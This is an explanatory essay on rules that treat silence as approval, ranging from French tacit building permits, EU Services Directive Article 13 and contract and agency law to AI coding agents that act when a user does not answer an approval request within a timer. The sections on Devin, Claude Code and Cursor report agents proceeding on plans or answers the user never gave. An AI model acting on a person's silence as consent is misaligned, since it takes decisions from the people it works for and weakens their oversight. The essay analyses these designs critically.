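# Deemed approval, silence as consent, and AI agents that proceed when no one answers

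## What it means for silence to count as approval

A silence rule sets in advance what happens if nobody answers a request by a deadline. Legislatures write such rules for building permits and business licences, diplomats use them to adopt texts, and sellers use them to renew subscriptions. Software companies have begun to build them into AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Depending on the rule, an unanswered request may be granted, refused, passed to someone else or left pending.

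Tacit approval, or deemed approval, arises by law because the authority did not answer in time, whereas express approval comes from an actual answer. In France, for example, anyone who applies to build a house gets a receipt on filing, the French government's *Récépissé de dépôt d’une demande de permis de construire* (2024). Under its terms, the town hall normally has two months to decide. An applicant who has heard nothing by then holds a *permis tacite*, a tacit permit, and can start building after a few formalities. A later edition of the form keeps the two-month period (French government, 2026).

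Devin, a coding agent made by the company Cognition, allows much less time for a response. It reads the user's instructions, searches the code and proposes a plan. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, it then waits thirty seconds by default for feedback and starts on the plan if none comes. The user can change this in the settings, or click "Wait for my approval" to make Devin wait. With Devin, as in the earlier case, work begins even though the reviewer, meaning the person or body entitled to approve or refuse, has said nothing.

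### Four things that can follow from silence

European administrative lawyers usually distinguish two outcomes of silence. In a questionnaire for a 2023 seminar, ACA-Europe, an association of the European Union's supreme administrative courts, called these the positive model, in which a claim not refused in time counts as granted, and the negative model, in which silence counts as refusal. Most legal systems have both. The negative model, or deemed refusal, is usually meant to help the applicant, because a court can review a refusal but it is hard to appeal when there is no decision.

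In English planning law, treating silence as refusal leads to a third outcome, in which the request passes to someone else. If a council has not decided in time, section 78 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, in *Part III Control over development*, lets the applicant appeal to the Secretary of State. For the purposes of that appeal, the law assumes that the council refused, so that the Secretary of State can consider an application nobody has yet assessed. Planning Portal's *What to do if your application is refused or delayed* explains that the usual period is eight weeks and that the council can no longer decide the application once the applicant appeals. Appeals take several months, so the applicant may do better to wait and ask the council when it expects to decide.

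The fourth outcome is that the request stays pending, though the applicant may still have a remedy. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU institution's silence counts as neither approval nor refusal, but a court can rule on whether the failure to act was lawful (Eliantonio, 2020, *Silence of the EU Authorities*).

Office software offers nearly the same options. Microsoft sells a tool for periodic access reviews, in which a manager or group owner confirms which people should still have access to a group or application. The administrator who sets up a review must choose what happens "if reviewers don't respond": no change, remove access, approve access, or take the system's recommendation. Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* describes one configuration in which the system recommends removing anyone who has not signed in for 30 days,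 and applies that recommendation wherever the reviewer gave no answer. The person under review keeps access under both "no change" and "approve access." Leaving a decision pending has the same practical effect as approval when someone already has the permission, but is much closer to refusal when someone is asking for a new one.

### The parts of a silence rule

Rules that treat silence as approval can differ in almost every way that matters to the people under them, including who set the rule, when the waiting period starts, what stops it, which requests the rule excludes and whether anyone can undo the approval.

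The French receipt covers all of these points in two pages. The state set the rule, not the applicant or the town hall. The two-month period starts when the town hall receives the application. During the first month, the authority can write to say that documents are missing, that a different period applies because other services must give an opinion, or that the law allows no tacit permit for that type of project. Any such letter replaces the receipt. Suspending or restarting a deadline this way is called clock-stopping, and it is the authority's main defence against a deadline it cannot meet. If the authority sends no letter in the first month, it can no longer change the two-month period.

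Under the French rule, a tacit permit gives the applicant a start date, but its legality remains open to challenge for a while longer. The builder has to send the mayor a notice that work is starting, and post on the site both the receipt and a panel, visible from the public road, that describes the project. Third parties, meaning people affected by an approval who are neither requester nor reviewer, then have two months from that posting to contest the permit's legality. The authority has three months from the date of the permit to withdraw it if it considers the permit illegal, but must first warn the holder and let the holder respond.

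Devin's rule has much weaker safeguards. Cognition, which makes the agent requesting approval, set the default, and the user can override it. Cognition doesn't list any plans that are exempt from the timer. It advises users to click "Wait for my approval" for complex tasks, so the user whose silence would count as approval has to decide which plans to exempt. The timer runs for thirty seconds, so only a user who is looking at the screen has a chance to object. Microsoft's reviews allow far longer, up to 27 days for a monthly review. Microsoft emails the reviewers at the start by default and can remind them halfway through. An administrator can also choose to block rejected guests from signing in for 30 days before they are deleted, and can restore a guest's access in that time if the removal was a mistake.

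### What a silent reviewer may be thinking

A rule can give silence a legal effect without assuming anything about what the reviewer thinks. The French permit is valid even if the planning officer lost the drawings. But people often defend silence rules by arguing that a reviewer who objected would have said so, which is a factual claim that can be wrong in several ways.

A reviewer who stays silent may have read the request and agreed with it, ignored it, or never received it. Some reviewers have read it but cannot act because they are ill, lack the authority or are waiting for another office. If the reviewer is a committee, it may be deadlocked, with half its members firmly opposed. A reviewer may also still be deciding. In July 2026, a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was still weighing the options when the agent picked one for him after 60 seconds, as he recounted in *Make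 Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026). Anthropic has since changed this default to an opt-in setting.

Software can hide these differences from the agent. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, complained in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that Cursor reported a timeout to the agent as if he had clicked "Skip". A skip gives the agent reason to think the person saw the question and did not care about the answer, but a timeout does not.

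How much silence tells anyone about a hidden objection follows from Bayes' rule:

P(objects | silent) = P(silent | objects) × P(objects) / P(silent)

Here "objects" means that the reviewer would refuse the request if they read and considered it. The left side is the probability that the reviewer objects, given that they said nothing. On the right, P(objects) is the share of all requests that the reviewer would refuse, P(silent | objects) is the share of those requests that the reviewer leaves unanswered, and P(silent) is the share of all requests that the reviewer leaves unanswered.

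Two imaginary reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, 100 of which they would object to if they read them. They reply only to object, and they object to every such request they read. One reads 95% of the requests and the other reads 10%, and neither can tell before reading a request whether they would object to it.

| | Reads 95% | Reads 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the reviewer would refuse | 100 | 100 |
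| Of these, refused aloud | 95 | 10 |
| Of these, met with silence | 5 | 90 |
| All requests met with silence | 905 | 990 |
| P(objects \| silent) | 5/905 ≈ 0.6% | 90/990 ≈ 9.1% |

Silence is good evidence of agreement only when people who object usually say so. Imagine two reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests and would object to 100 of them if they read them all. The first reads carefully and objects to 95 before the deadline, while the second objects to only 10. If the first reviewer doesn't respond to a request, the chance that it is unwanted falls from 10% to about half of one percent. If the second doesn't respond, it falls only to about 9%. When silence counts as approval, 5 unwanted requests go through under the first reviewer and 90 under the second.

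It also matters how the reviewer handles acceptable requests. Suppose the careful reader answers everything he reads, so that silence means only that he did not read the request. He would have objected to 5 of the 50 requests he leaves unanswered, which puts the probability of an objection back at 10%. An agent's user who normally clicks "approve" is this kind of reviewer, so a missing click may carry no information. Silence can also raise the probability of an objection. Suppose a user approves 80% of acceptable plans within thirty seconds but takes longer over most unacceptable ones, and so answers only 40% of those in time. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 of them unacceptable, the user leaves 180 acceptable and 60 unacceptable plans unanswered, and the probability of an objection rises from 10% to 25%. In general, silence lowers the probability of an objection only if people who object are less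 likely to stay silent than people who don't.

### Approval requests and timeouts

A language model only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call a harness, carries out the actions specified in that text, such as editing a file or running a command, and decides which of them need a person's permission. An approval request is a message prompting a person to permit an action, accept a plan or answer a question. A timeout is a time limit for answering it. If no one answers in time, a proceed-on-timeout setting lets the agent act, while a deny-on-timeout setting treats the request as refused.

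Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn from building one harness and testing ten others by hand, compares three ways to handle an unanswered request. Denying the request after a timeout keeps the work from stalling, but it "answers for the person". Waiting indefinitely leaves the decision with the person but stalls the task. Sending a single reminder after a delay also leaves the decision with the person, and tells them once that something is waiting. Joshi does not list proceeding after a timeout as an option, and requires that a running harness never answer an approval request automatically. Four of the five harnesses tested on this point wait indefinitely. For work that starts when nobody is there, such as a scheduled overnight job, Joshi recommends immediately refusing anything that would need approval, because the request would otherwise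 wait forever.

Designs for business use also tend not to treat silence as approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a control layer for company agents in which an approval request that times out ends in "Terminate or Hold", depending on how the organisation has configured it. Its examples of actions that might need approval include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process.

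Waiting for approval wastes the time an agent was supposed to save only if the agent can do just one thing at a time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the blocked action with all its details, lets the agent carry on with other tasks, and resumes from the same point once an answer arrives. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who oversees several agents and checks in only occasionally. A question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question. Meanwhile, the agent works on whatever does not depend on the answer. Whether the person is available in any period is random and unrelated to the content of the question. Silence in this model therefore means that nobody has looked yet, and the agent has no reason to treat it as consent.

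Express approval can also be unreliable. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. Earlier research they cite found that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant more than they should. A yes from someone who has stopped reading means little more than that person's silence, though it does show that the message arrived.

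### Whom the rule protects

Governments adopted deemed approval to protect people from slow authorities. Article 13(4) of the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006) makes tacit authorisation the default for many service businesses. The directive lists excessively long waits for a response and the arbitrary use of official powers among the problems it addresses. The Polish government's *Silent Approval Procedure* gives a similar reason, that businesses had to wait for a formal decision even in straightforward cases.

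Deemed approval rules rest on the applicant's claim against the state. Because the state forbids people to build or trade without permission, it owes them a decision, and applicants who meet the published conditions are usually entitled to approval. An authority that does not decide in time breaches its duty, while the applicant bears the consequences of the delay. Deemed approval shifts those consequences to the authority.

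Almost none of this applies to an agent that asks its own user. The user has no duty to answer the agent. A slow reply mostly hurts the user, who can end the delay at any time by responding. Letting the agent proceed on silence therefore protects no harmed applicant, and it takes a decision away from the person the agent works for.

A better argument for proceeding is based on the user's own wishes. If a user tells an agent to go ahead unless it hears otherwise within ten minutes, an agent that proceeds is following an instruction given in advance. Who set the rule therefore matters much more for AI agents than it does in permitting. A thirty-second timer can be a user's considered choice or a vendor's default that the user never noticed, and only the user's choice is evidence of what the user wants.

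In a large organisation, a security officer who ignores requests from a colleague's agent delays someone else, much as a planning department does. The complaint is still the colleague's, not the agent's, and the employer can settle it by naming a second reviewer.

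## Contract and agency law on silence

Someone who writes "I will go ahead unless I hear from you" is trying to decide what another person's silence will mean, and contract law generally gives that attempt no effect. The person making an offer (the offeror) may set a deadline and say how the other person (the offeree) should accept, but cannot turn a failure to reply into a promise.

### Felthouse v Bindley

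The leading English case is *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), decided by the Court of Common Pleas. In December 1860 Paul Felthouse, a London builder, discussed buying a horse from his nephew John. The uncle thought they had agreed on £30, and the nephew thought they had agreed on 30 guineas (£31 10s). On 2 January 1861 the uncle wrote offering to split the difference at £30 15s, and added that if he heard no more he would consider the horse his. The nephew never answered, but he did mean to sell, and when he auctioned his farm stock in February he told the auctioneer, William Bindley, that this horse was already sold. Bindley forgot and sold it for £33.

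The uncle sued Bindley for conversion, meaning wrongful dealing with someone else's property, so he had to show that he owned the horse on the day of the auction. He won £33 at trial but lost before the full court. Mr Justice Willes held that the uncle had no right to impose a sale on his nephew just because the nephew had not written to refuse. The nephew had decided to sell "in his own mind", but he had not told his uncle or done anything to bind himself. Until the auction, the uncle could have withdrawn the offer, or the nephew could have accepted it by letter.

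The usual justification for the rule that silence is not acceptance is the offeree's freedom. Sending an offer costs almost nothing, and if silence counted as acceptance, anyone could force strangers to either write a refusal or pay. Bensamoun (2006) traces the French rule to an 1870 judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, and also grounds it in respect for individual liberty.

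Another justification is that silence is poor evidence of agreement. The parties in *Allied Marine Ltd v Vale do Rio Doce SA (The Leonidas D)* (1985) had left an arbitration dormant for years, and Lord Justice Robert Goff found it hard to imagine how silence and inaction could be "anything but equivocal". The American treatise writer Samuel Williston pointed out in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept* that silence stays ambiguous even when the offeror has said it will count as assent.

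Neither justification fits the facts of the case very well. The nephew wanted the sale, and his instruction to the auctioneer was good evidence of it. The uncle had said that he needed no reply, and he was not pestering anyone. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Guidance on questions in the book* raises a further difficulty by asking students what would have happened if Bindley had kept the horse out of the sale and the uncle had then refused to take it. If silence can never be acceptance, the uncle could have escaped a bargain on terms he wrote himself, and a rule meant to protect offerees like the nephew would have hurt him.

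The judges left room for a different answer if the dispute had been between uncle and nephew, where Mr Justice Keating said there would probably have been "some difficulty". Willes gave a second reason for his decision. Even if the two had made an oral bargain before the auction, the only written evidence of the nephew's agreement was a letter he sent two days after the auction, and that letter could not retroactively affect someone who had dealt with the horse in the meantime. The case therefore most firmly supports the narrow rule that a private understanding between two people does not bind a third party who acts before either of them has made it definite.

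Austen-Baker (2006), in *Offeree silence and contractual agreement*, defends the rule, which he found "alive and well", and rejects both a duty to speak and the other supposed exceptions. In his view, silence never counts as accepting an offer, although conduct can.

### The rule in three modern texts

Under Article 18(1) of the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), "silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." A statement or other conduct indicating assent does, according to the text in a case digest by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. The words "in itself" leave room for exceptions. *Acceptance of an Offer* (Butler and Mueller, 2016) notes that an established practice between the parties can create one.

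Under Article 1120 of the French Civil Code, silence does not count as acceptance unless legislation, usage, business dealings or other particular circumstances make it so (*The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*, official English translation by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker).

Section 69 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, allows silence to operate as acceptance in three situations, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) summarises. In the first, the offeree takes the benefit of services while able to reject them and with reason to know that the provider expects payment. In the second, the offeror has said that no reply is necessary, and the offeree stays silent intending to accept. In the third, previous dealings make it reasonable to expect the offeree to speak up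 if he does not want the deal.

The second of these would probably have changed the result between the two Felthouses, because the uncle had invited acceptance by silence and the nephew intended to accept. The test depends on what the offeree actually intended, so an offeror cannot use it to bind someone who ignored the letter, but it protects an offeree who relied on the offeror's words.

### When silence does bind

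Earlier dealings are the most common exception. UNCITRAL lists *Filanto v Chilewich*, a New York federal decision of 14 April 1992, as a case in which a course of dealing created a duty to answer an offer. An Italian shoe manufacturer received a written agreement with an arbitration clause, knew that the buyer had opened a letter of credit in reliance on the agreement, and waited months before objecting to the clause. The court held that the manufacturer had objected too late.

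The Cour de cassation (2005) reached a similar result for a customer who had received a second estimate from an archaeological body he was already dealing with. He had neither accepted the estimate nor said he was ending the relationship. He argued that the lower court had wrongly required him to prove that he had not consented. The Cour de cassation rejected this argument and held that silence alone is not acceptance, but that circumstances can give it that meaning.

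Someone who takes the benefit of a service may have to pay for it. If a homeowner watches a carpenter repair a collapsing porch, knowing that the carpenter expects payment, the homeowner accepts the offer by staying silent. This is partly because the homeowner could easily have stopped the work, and partly because a repair can't be returned. Under older American law, according to the treatise chapter *Communication By Conduct Implied Contracts*, a newspaper subscriber who kept collecting the paper from the post office owed the subscription price even after telling the publisher to stop. Under modern consumer law, people often owe nothing for goods they didn't order.

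An offeree can also promise in advance that silence will mean yes. The Court of Appeal considered this in *Selectmove Ltd, Re* (1993), a dispute over unpaid tax. In July 1991 Selectmove's managing director, Mr ffooks, proposed to a tax collector, Mr Polland, that the company pay its arrears at £1,000 a month from the following February. On ffooks's account, which the court assumed to be true, Polland answered that he needed his superiors' approval and would get back to the company if the proposal was unacceptable. The company heard nothing until October, when the Revenue demanded £24,650 and threatened to have the company wound up.

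Lord Justice Peter Gibson observed that the older authorities concerned offerors who tried to impose on someone else the rule that silence means acceptance. An offeree who sets that rule himself is "undertaking to speak" if he does not want the contract, and the judge saw no reason in principle why the offeree should not be bound. The judge left the point open because the company lost for other reasons. A user who tells a software agent to proceed unless it hears otherwise is in much the same position as that offeree.

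Section 362 of the German Commercial Code (HGB) imposes a duty to reply on merchants whose business involves handling transactions for others, such as brokers and freight forwarders. If such a merchant receives an order for these services from an existing business contact, or from someone to whom it had offered them, it must answer without delay, and silence counts as acceptance. The section does not cover ordinary offers to sell goods.

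A Tennessee court applied similar reasoning to a wholesaler in *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* (1919). The seller's travelling salesman had taken an order for meal, subject to the seller's approval. He called on the buyer every week, but neither he nor the seller said that the order had been rejected. When the buyer asked for shipment in late May, the seller denied that there was a contract. The court held that the seller had waited an unreasonable time, so its silence counted as acceptance. The seller had solicited the order and kept the power to refuse it, so it could wait to see what happened to prices while the buyer stayed committed.

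German courts have also developed a rule for commercial confirmation letters, which one merchant sends another after negotiations to set out what they agreed. A recipient who does not object promptly is bound by the letter, even if it differs somewhat from what they discussed. The recipient is not bound if the sender misstated the deal in bad faith or departed from it so far that no one could expect the recipient to agree. Perales Viscasillas, in *Modification and Termination of the Contract (Art. 29 CISG)*, describes merchants using such letters to confirm new oral contracts and oral changes to existing ones.

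In all these exceptions, the silent party had a reason to expect silence to be binding, usually because of something it had done. The shoe manufacturer had an existing relationship with the buyer, and the wholesaler had sought the order. Such a party also has a strong incentive to object, so its silence is better evidence of agreement than a stranger's would be, though it isn't proof. The shoe manufacturer did object to the clause, but the court bound it anyway because the other side had reasonably relied on its silence.

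Without such a reason, even professionals in the middle of a transaction can stay silent without being taken to agree. In an English appeal reported by Estates Gazette, one side argued that the other side's solicitor had extended the completion deadline by not replying with his clients' answer. The court held that the solicitor had no duty to reply that day, and that no reasonably competent solicitor would have read his silence as agreement to postpone.

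### Authority from a principal who does not object

Contract law determines whether silence binds two people to each other. An approval request usually raises a question of agency law instead, about whether someone already acting for another person may take one more step on that person's behalf. The person or company acting is the agent, and the one they act for is the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main kinds of authority. A principal can grant actual authority expressly, or a court can infer it from conduct and circumstances. Ostensible authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to believe that the agent has authority, and the third party reasonably relies on this.

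A principal's acquiescence can create actual authority over time. In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1967), the chairman of an English company acted as its managing director, although the board had never appointed him to that role. He regularly committed the company to deals and told the board afterwards, and the board let him carry on. When the company later tried to escape a guarantee and an indemnity he had signed, the Court of Appeal held that the board's acquiescence had given him implied actual authority to sign them.

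This doctrine applies only to conduct the principal knows about. A board that never hears about its chairman's deals has not acquiesced in them, and letting him sign supply contracts for years does not authorize him to sell the factory. The principal can also end the arrangement by objecting. Under Article 1155 of the French Civil Code, authority defined in general terms covers only acts of conservation or management.

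Agents also cannot enlarge their own authority by what they say about it, and the company's case in *Selectmove* failed on this point. Only Polland had promised to speak up, and he had made clear that he could not approve the proposal himself. The company argued that he at least had ostensible authority to convey his superiors' acceptance by staying silent. The Court of Appeal answered that such authority must come from something the principal says or does. The superiors had given ffooks no reason to think they would accept through Polland's silence, and as far as he knew, they might never have seen the proposal.

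Under Article 1158 of French law, a third party who doubts an agent's authority may write to the principal and ask for confirmation within a reasonable time. The letter must state that if no reply arrives in time, the agent will be deemed to have authority for the act in question. Two other provisions work similarly. Article 1123 allows a prospective buyer to ask whether someone else holds a right of first refusal and intends to use it, and Article 1183 lets one party to a defective contract require the other to sue within six months or lose the right to have it annulled.

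Like the uncle's letter, each of these notices puts a burden on someone who never asked for it. But here the legislature made the rule, the sender must state the effect of silence, and the recipient is already connected to the matter because they appointed the agent, obtained a right of first refusal or entered the contract. Warsmann (2017), a legislator, proposed in *Amendement No CL19* to delete the rule on agents' deemed authority from Article 1158, arguing that it made a principal's silence count as acceptance. The amendment was withdrawn before debate.

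### Ratification by silence

If an agent acts without authority, the principal may ratify the act, which gives it the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Ratification can be express, or a court can infer it from conduct, including a failure to object. In *Prince v Clark* (1823), an agent told to invest the proceeds of a sale in particular goods bought something else and wrote to tell the owner. The owner did not object within a reasonable time, and the court held him to the purchase.

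The justification is fairness to people who need to know whether the principal accepts the transaction. A principal allowed to stay silent indefinitely could speculate at the agent's expense, keeping the goods if their price rose and disowning the purchase if it fell.

Silence ratifies an act only if the principal knew the material facts and had a reasonable time to object. A principal who never received the agent's report, or received one that left out the price, has not ratified the act by staying silent. Ratification also cannot take away property rights that a third party acquired in the meantime, a limit close to Willes's second reason in *Felthouse*. Most importantly for an agent deciding whether to act, ratification comes too late to serve as permission. An agent who goes ahead in the hope of ratification risks the principal's refusal, and may then have to compensate the third party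 for claiming authority that did not exist.

### Agents who cannot reach the principal

Agency of necessity is the legal doctrine that best fits an unanswered approval request. It allows someone to act without the principal's consent in an emergency, typically to save property in their care. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse addressed to its owner arrived by train at Sandy station, and nobody was there to collect it. The railway had nowhere to keep the horse and sent it to a livery stable. The owner refused to pay the stable's charges and left the horse there for months, until the railway paid the bill and delivered the horse to him. The court made him reimburse the railway because it could not reasonably have left the horse without care.

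Courts have kept agency of necessity narrow. An agent may act without instructions only in an emergency and when it is practically impossible to get them, and must act reasonably and in good faith for the principal's benefit. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a strike delayed a consignment of tomatoes at Weymouth, and the railway sold them locally because they were going bad. It had to pay damages because it could have contacted the owner first. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), London agents sold furs they were holding for a Romanian buyer whom they could not reach because of the First World War. The court found no necessity, since furs keep in storage.

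*China-Pacific v Food Corporation of India*, known as *The Winson* (1981), dealt with a principal who could be reached but gave no instructions. A ship carrying wheat to India ran aground on a reef in the South China Sea. Salvors took part of the cargo to Manila and paid to store it under cover so that it would not spoil. The cargo owner knew of this but later disputed the bill, and the House of Lords made the owner pay.

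Lord Diplock separated two issues that earlier cases had treated as one: whether an agent of necessity can bind the principal to a contract with a third party, and whether a person looking after goods can recover the reasonable cost of preserving them. He preferred to use the term "agent of necessity" only for the first. For reimbursement, it was enough that the owner had been told of the situation and had failed to give instructions. The salvors had a duty to take care of the wheat and, with it, a right to recover their costs.

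In *The Winson*, the owner's silence had a limited legal effect. It supported the salvors' claim for the cost of keeping the wheat in the condition in which they had received it, but it would not have entitled them to sell the cargo merely because a buyer had made a good offer.

### Applying these doctrines to AI agents

Legal writers disagree about how far any of this applies to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) starts from the American definition of agency, under which the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software gives no such agreement. A survey of the field, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), reports one proposal to amend agency law to recognise computer programs as agents, and another to design AI agents that obey the law even when their principals tell them not to. It also observes that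 this literature relies heavily on the common law and neglects other legal systems. That focus can miss rules such as the French notice procedure.

The survey summarises several problems identified by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, two of which bear directly on silence: it is difficult to establish what an AI agent knows and ought to disclose, and the limits of its authority may be unclear. Acquiescence and ratification both depend on the principal knowing what the agent has done. A user who receives a one-line summary of forty actions, or a log too long to read, may not know enough for silence to count as either, even if the log records every action.

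A business may be liable to third parties for what its software does even if it never approved the particular act. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's misstatements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. Businesses therefore have good reason to decide beforehand what their software is authorized to do.

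They propose recording that authority in advance in a registered instrument, which a program checks before each action, and referring to a person only what the instrument cannot resolve. They leave one difficulty open. If an agent shows a supplier a digital credential that overstates what its user has allowed, the user might be bound as though they had personally vouched for the agent. *Selectmove* suggests that whether the user is bound should depend on who issued the credential, because an agent's own claims about its authority do not bind anyone else.

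## EU legislation on tacit authorisation

A legislature can decide what a public authority's silence will mean, a power that private parties seldom have over another person's silence. The European Union used this power for much of the service economy in Article 13 of its 2006 Services Directive. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law, a step called transposition, and the deadline for this one was 28 December 2009. Article 13 covers permits to open or run a service business, such as a hotel, an estate agency or an architect's practice. The Directive excludes transport, healthcare, financial services and gambling. It also excludes general planning and building rules, so the French building permit described earlier does not depend on it.

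### From application to deemed grant

Article 13(3) requires the period for deciding an application to be reasonable, fixed in advance and public. Each member state chooses the length, and the European Commission's *Handbook on implementation of the Services Directive* says that complex permits may need longer than simple ones.

The period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. If something is missing, the authority must say so "as quickly as possible" and explain how this may affect the period, but the Directive sets no deadline for checking the file. An authority that finds a document missing in the last week can therefore argue that the period never began. The French building rules are stricter, giving the town hall one month to ask for missing documents. The acknowledgement required by Article 13(5) must state the period, the available remedies and, where applicable,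 that silence will count as approval, but it need not confirm that the file is complete.

Applicants can also file through a "point of single contact", an office or website meant to handle every formality in one place. The Handbook counts the period from when this contact point has all the documents. The European Court of Auditors' *Single market for services* (2026) found that 16 member states run a central contact point, and that only those in France, Poland and Sweden met all of the Directive's requirements. An applicant who cannot file everything in one place may find it harder to prove when the file was complete.

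The authority may extend the period once, for a limited time, if the complexity of the case justifies it. It has to give reasons and notify the applicant before the original period runs out.

Suppose a tour operator applies on 1 March for a licence that the authority has 60 days to decide on, but forgets its proof of insurance and sends it on 20 March. The 60 days then run from 20 March to 19 May. If the authority writes on 15 May that it needs 30 more days, and explains why, the new deadline is 18 June. If it writes on 20 May, the operator already has its licence.

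Article 13(4) deems the permit granted "failing a response" within the original or extended period. Because it uses "response" rather than "decision", an authority could try to argue that a letter merely promising an answer prevents deemed approval. That reading would make the limits on extensions pointless, since any authority could avoid them by sending such a letter.

### The public-interest exception

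States may put "different arrangements" in place where overriding reasons relating to the public interest justify them, "including a legitimate interest of third parties". The Directive's long list of such reasons includes public safety, consumer protection, fraud prevention, the urban environment, historic heritage and cultural policy.

Read loosely, the exception would cover every permit. Article 9 lets a state require a permit only if an overriding reason in the public interest justifies it, so every lawful permit scheme already has a reason from the list. For Article 13(4) to have any effect, the state must also have a reason for not letting silence grant that particular kind of permit. The European Commission's *Detailed information on the implementation of Directive 2006/123/EC* (2012), a staff review of how states had applied the Directive, supports this reading. It says that arrangements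 other than tacit authorisation should be "the exception rather than the rule", and that states should not apply them case by case. An authority therefore cannot miss the deadline and then decide that this application was too sensitive to grant by silence.

Article 9 also makes tacit approval harder to justify. A state may require prior authorisation only if no less restrictive measure would work, in particular because a later inspection would come too late. But when a permit arises from silence, a later inspection is the only check left. Tacit approval is therefore poorly suited to schemes that need a prior check, and states perhaps should not require a permit where they could do without one. The European Commission encourages states to replace permits with simple declarations or monitoring where they can.

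The Commission answers that authorities have enough time. The state sets the period to match the work, the period starts only when the file is complete, and the authority can extend it for a hard case. This is a fair reply about how often silence will occur in a well-staffed office, but it does not help with the applications that nobody examined, which are what Article 13(4) is about.

A state that uses the exception cannot easily use deemed refusal either, because a refusal by silence gives no reasons for a court to review. Article 10(6) requires authorities to give full reasons for refusing a permit and allows applicants to challenge the refusal. The Handbook applies both requirements to states that opt out of tacit approval, and adds that their procedures must still be fast.

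### How member states transposed the rule

Twenty member states transposed the Directive late, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Has the Commission ensured effective implementation of the Services Directive?* (2016). By the Commission's 2012 review, most had adopted tacit approval as a general principle, but its practical effect varied widely. The table gives the review's examples.

| Approach | Examples in 2012 |
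|---|---|
| General rule that applies unless the law for a sector provides otherwise | Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia |
| General principle that takes effect only where the law for a sector adopts it | Austria, Czech Republic, Germany, Romania, Slovakia |
| General rule with a list of excluded sectors or laws | Luxembourg |
| No general rule | Denmark, France, Sweden |

The first two approaches have opposite effects when a licensing law does not mention silence. The applicant gets tacit approval in Estonia but not in Austria. In the Netherlands, a deemed permit takes effect on the third day after the deadline. Italy had a general rule before the Directive, but its regions, which are responsible for many service sectors, did not apply the principle consistently. France adopted tacit approval sector by sector, including for travel agents and modelling agencies.

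Nobody seems to have counted how many permits states exempted from tacit approval. The European Commission called for limits on exceptions but gave no total. In its 2026 report, the European Court of Auditors did not examine whether states had implemented the Directive correctly, but the report helps explain why a count would be difficult. States must notify the Commission of certain new requirements for service businesses, but not of new authorisation schemes. The Commission proposed to close this gap in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2021. A state can therefore create a permit and exempt it from tacit approval without reporting either step under the notification procedure.

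The economic evidence is no better. The Commission's 2012 review estimated that the Directive as a whole would add 0.81% to the EU's GDP, mostly within five to ten years. The review scored each barrier to business as 1 if a state had kept it, 0.8 if the state had made it less strict, and 0 if the state had abolished it. Introducing tacit approval could count as making a requirement less strict. The 20% reduction was therefore an assumption, so the estimate cannot show whether tacit approval made any permit faster. The auditors also noted that the study forecast the effects of removing barriers and did not measure them.

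### Environmental permits and the Court of Justice

Years before the Services Directive, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had ruled out tacit authorisation for several kinds of environmental permit. In 1991, it held in *Commission v Italy* (C-360/87) that Italy could not let silence authorise discharges covered by the EU's groundwater directive. In 2001, it applied the same reasoning in *Commission v Belgium* (C-230/00) to five directives on waste, dangerous substances in water, groundwater, air pollution from industrial plants, and the assessment of projects' environmental effects.

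Four of these directives required prior authorisation, and the fifth required an assessment before the authority gave its consent. The Court concluded that national authorities had to examine every application individually. A permit granted automatically when a deadline passes is valid even if no one has examined the application, so a state that allows such permits cannot guarantee that examination.

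The groundwater directive also required a permit to specify where, how and in what quantity the holder could discharge a substance, and what monitoring would follow. An authority that stays silent sets no conditions of its own, so at best the permit contains only what the applicant proposed.

These duties protect people other than the applicant, such as those who drink the water or live near the plant. They are no more to blame for an authority's delay than the applicant is, yet tacit approval would make them bear the consequences. A state can still set a deadline for environmental permits, but it must enforce the deadline without skipping the assessment, for example through a court order requiring the authority to decide.

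The Services Directive avoids most of the conflict because its rules on permits do not apply to aspects of a scheme that other EU legislation governs. The Handbook's example is the waste directive, one of the five in the Belgian case. Since that directive requires permits, a state need not justify having them. But according to the European Commission, Articles 10 to 13 still apply to matters the waste directive leaves open, including the procedure. Taken literally, this would bring back tacit approval for waste permits, which the Court had already rejected. States could avoid this by using the public-interest exception, which the Handbook suggests for activities that could have a lasting effect on the environment. Luxembourg excluded waste management and pollution control from its general rule.

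### The energy permitting directive

A wind farm or power line may need consents from several authorities, only some of them environmental. On 10 December 2025 the Commission proposed a directive to speed up these procedures, as part of a package on electricity grids. EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on grid package* (2026) reports that permits for renewable energy can take up to nine years, depending on the country and technology, and that permits for storage installations take between one and seven. It also reports that transmission grids take around ten years to complete, and that permitting accounts for more than half of that time.

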